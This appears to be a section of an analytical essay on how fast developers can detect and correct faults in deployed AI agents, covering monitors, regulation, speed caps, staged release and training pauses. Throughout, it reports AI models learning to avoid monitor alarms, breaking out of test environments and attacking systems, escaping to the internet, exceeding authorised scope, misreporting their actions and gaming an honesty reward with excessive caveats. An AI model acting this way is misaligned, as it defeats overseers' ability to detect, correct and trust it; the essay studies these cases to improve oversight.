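A second automatic checker could watch the first, but if the two use similar models, they may miss the same things. Using a checker during training is also risky, because a model that loses reward whenever it sets off an alarm may learn to avoid the alarm and keep the bad behaviour. Anthropic modified its training monitor to avoid creating this incentive. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so a fast loop that works for one model may not work for the next.

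Laws change even more slowly than company standards. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021, before agents were in wide use. Its obligations for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest, more than six and a half years later. They argue that the Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents. A law could require companies to have a working fast loop, but legislators could not keep the loop's detailed standards up to date.

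### Using AI to revise objectives faster

Developers still have to change the objective itself, and AI can help with some parts of that work much more than others. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports two more figures from the same research, for technical questions and for building environments, which are also in the table.

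| Kind of work | Share of tasks agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The tasks agents help with correspond only loosely to the stages of correction. Monitoring a training run is a little like noticing a fault, but a training run produces records that an agent can read, while harm to a customer may leave none. Building environments is part of making and testing a fix, and writing code that serves models is part of deploying it. If agents help most with the early stages, a backlog of fixes could form in the later ones.

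These are also success rates, so they don't show how much time the agents save. Some failed attempts may still be useful. But work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

The stages of correction that speed up least will soon account for most of the lag. Suppose a team takes four days to diagnose a fault and six to build, test and release the fix. If AI cuts diagnosis to 0.4 days, the whole correction takes 6.4 days instead of 10. But if the agents that need correcting have also become twice as fast, they do 28% more before the fix is released than they did when it took 10 days. To keep pace, the team would also have to cut the other six days to 4.6.

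Agents' output has been growing very quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At eight hours per working day, each researcher had about 46 hours of agent work to keep track of every day. If researchers spent as much time checking in October as in May, each hour of agent work got about an eleventh as much attention.

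OpenAI has put more people on the problem. It reports that its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. That is much less than an elevenfold increase, but the two don't have to match, because one person can improve a monitor that covers thousands of agents. Some of the extra agent work may also have gone into finding and fixing faults.

Faster development gives users fixes sooner, but it also gives them new faults sooner, with little time for anyone to study them first. Infobae reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

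Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where they knew models could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. It had behaved much less badly before this training. Hasty corrections can overshoot, and this experiment suggests they could also replace a flawed objective with a worse one if developers retrain a model in environments they have not checked.

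### Slower and narrower action

Proposition 4 gives a formal reason for speed limits, since halving a robot's speed protects its guarantee as much as reviewing the robot twice as often does. *Deployment corrections* (2023) lists an hourly cap on a model's outputs among the steps a developer could take after release. If an insurer capped its agent at 100 claims an hour instead of 1,000, a fault that took a day to correct would affect at most 2,400 claims instead of 24,000. But the insurer would lose nine-tenths of the agent's speed, which was probably what made the agent worth buying.

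A limit can vary with the agent's record. Telukunta and colleagues borrow the idea of an error budget from engineers who run large online services. These engineers set how much failure they will accept over a period, and become more cautious as the service approaches that amount. An agent would similarly have a budget for bad decisions and lose some autonomy as it used up its budget. This restrains a good agent less than a permanent cap would, but it works only if someone counts the bad decisions promptly. The insurer whose complaints report arrived after 60 days would have left its faulty agent with full autonomy until then.

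Restricting only the most dangerous actions delays work much less than slowing every action. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, an average step took about 21 seconds without the check. If a person spent two minutes approving every step, the work would take nearly seven times as long. Anthropic's earlier analysis of customers' agents found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Approving only those would add about one second to the average step, if a person was always available and the system could recognise an irreversible action beforehand.

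Even then, the number of requests becomes a problem at scale. A company whose agents took a million actions a day would receive 8,000 requests for approval. Reviewing each for two minutes would take 33 people working eight-hour days. With only three reviewers, each request would get about 11 seconds, and approval would be little more than a formality. Automatic checks could reduce the number of requests, but people would then rely on the fast loop to filter what they see.

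Staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This extends OpenAI's iterative deployment to the stages of a single release.

A small first stage is better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If the partners run 1,000 tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will appear about once every ten days, and they may not recognise it the first time. If the system runs ten million tasks a day after full release, the same fault would occur 1,000 times a day. The developer has to choose between a longer first stage and a greater chance of discovering the fault only after full release.

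A developer can also let a model work at full speed where it can do little damage. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It abandoned some public tests and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. But an offline test may not reveal how a model behaves on real websites, where Anthropic had found the trouble.

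OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise concludes that the company should train its most advanced models without live internet access. The model that got online in September did so through a gap in this kind of isolation, so developers also need to monitor their models.

### Waiting until a response is ready

A long correction lag is less dangerous if the system is not yet in use. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act "while effective intervention remains possible". Developers can ask this before they deploy a system and, if the answer is no, wait until they have a response ready. Capability may still grow faster than control, but developers don't have to use each new capability as soon as it exists. But delaying a model's release mainly protects outsiders from its public use, and the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape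 both happened before release.

OpenAI chose to wait in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it told users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) similarly reports that it had become more persistent.

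This resembles the recommender example, in which pursuing one attribute eventually reduced another. Here, the developer measured both and noticed the problem before releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, 51 days after it announced the delay.

Testing a revision makes it safer but delays it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. If a new model fixes an old fault, users have to live with that fault until testing is finished.

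Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on what it might find. Suppose an insurer's current agent wrongly refuses ten claims a day, and its replacement would refuse none of them. Two more weeks of testing would allow 140 more wrong refusals. But the replacement might have a new fault that would cause 3,000 wrong refusals before anyone fixed it. Suppose the testing would be certain to find this fault if it existed. If the chance of the fault were one in ten, waiting would prevent 300 wrong refusals on average. If the chance were one in 50, waiting would prevent only 60, and the insurer should release the replacement at once. Developers rarely know these odds, but they can reduce the harm from waiting by blocking the known fault with a quick, narrow check while they test the replacement properly.

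Pausing training is also expensive. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks. After the September escape, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as it disclosed in November. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and research delays. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features.

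OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposes common standards under which companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal does not settle how these standards would be enforced. The pauses show that a developer can slow down for a few weeks despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that one would do so for a year while its rivals carried on.

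Withdrawing a model is most effective before it has acted on the outside world. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a reviewer who did not exist, and was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. The company went back to a version from before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training, losing three days of work.

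Rolling back a deployed agent does not reverse what it has done. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have recovered the console. Developers can make some actions reversible by delaying their effects. If an insurer waited 24 hours before sending each payment its agent approved, it could cancel the bad ones if staff found the fault in that time, but every honest customer would wait an extra day for the money.
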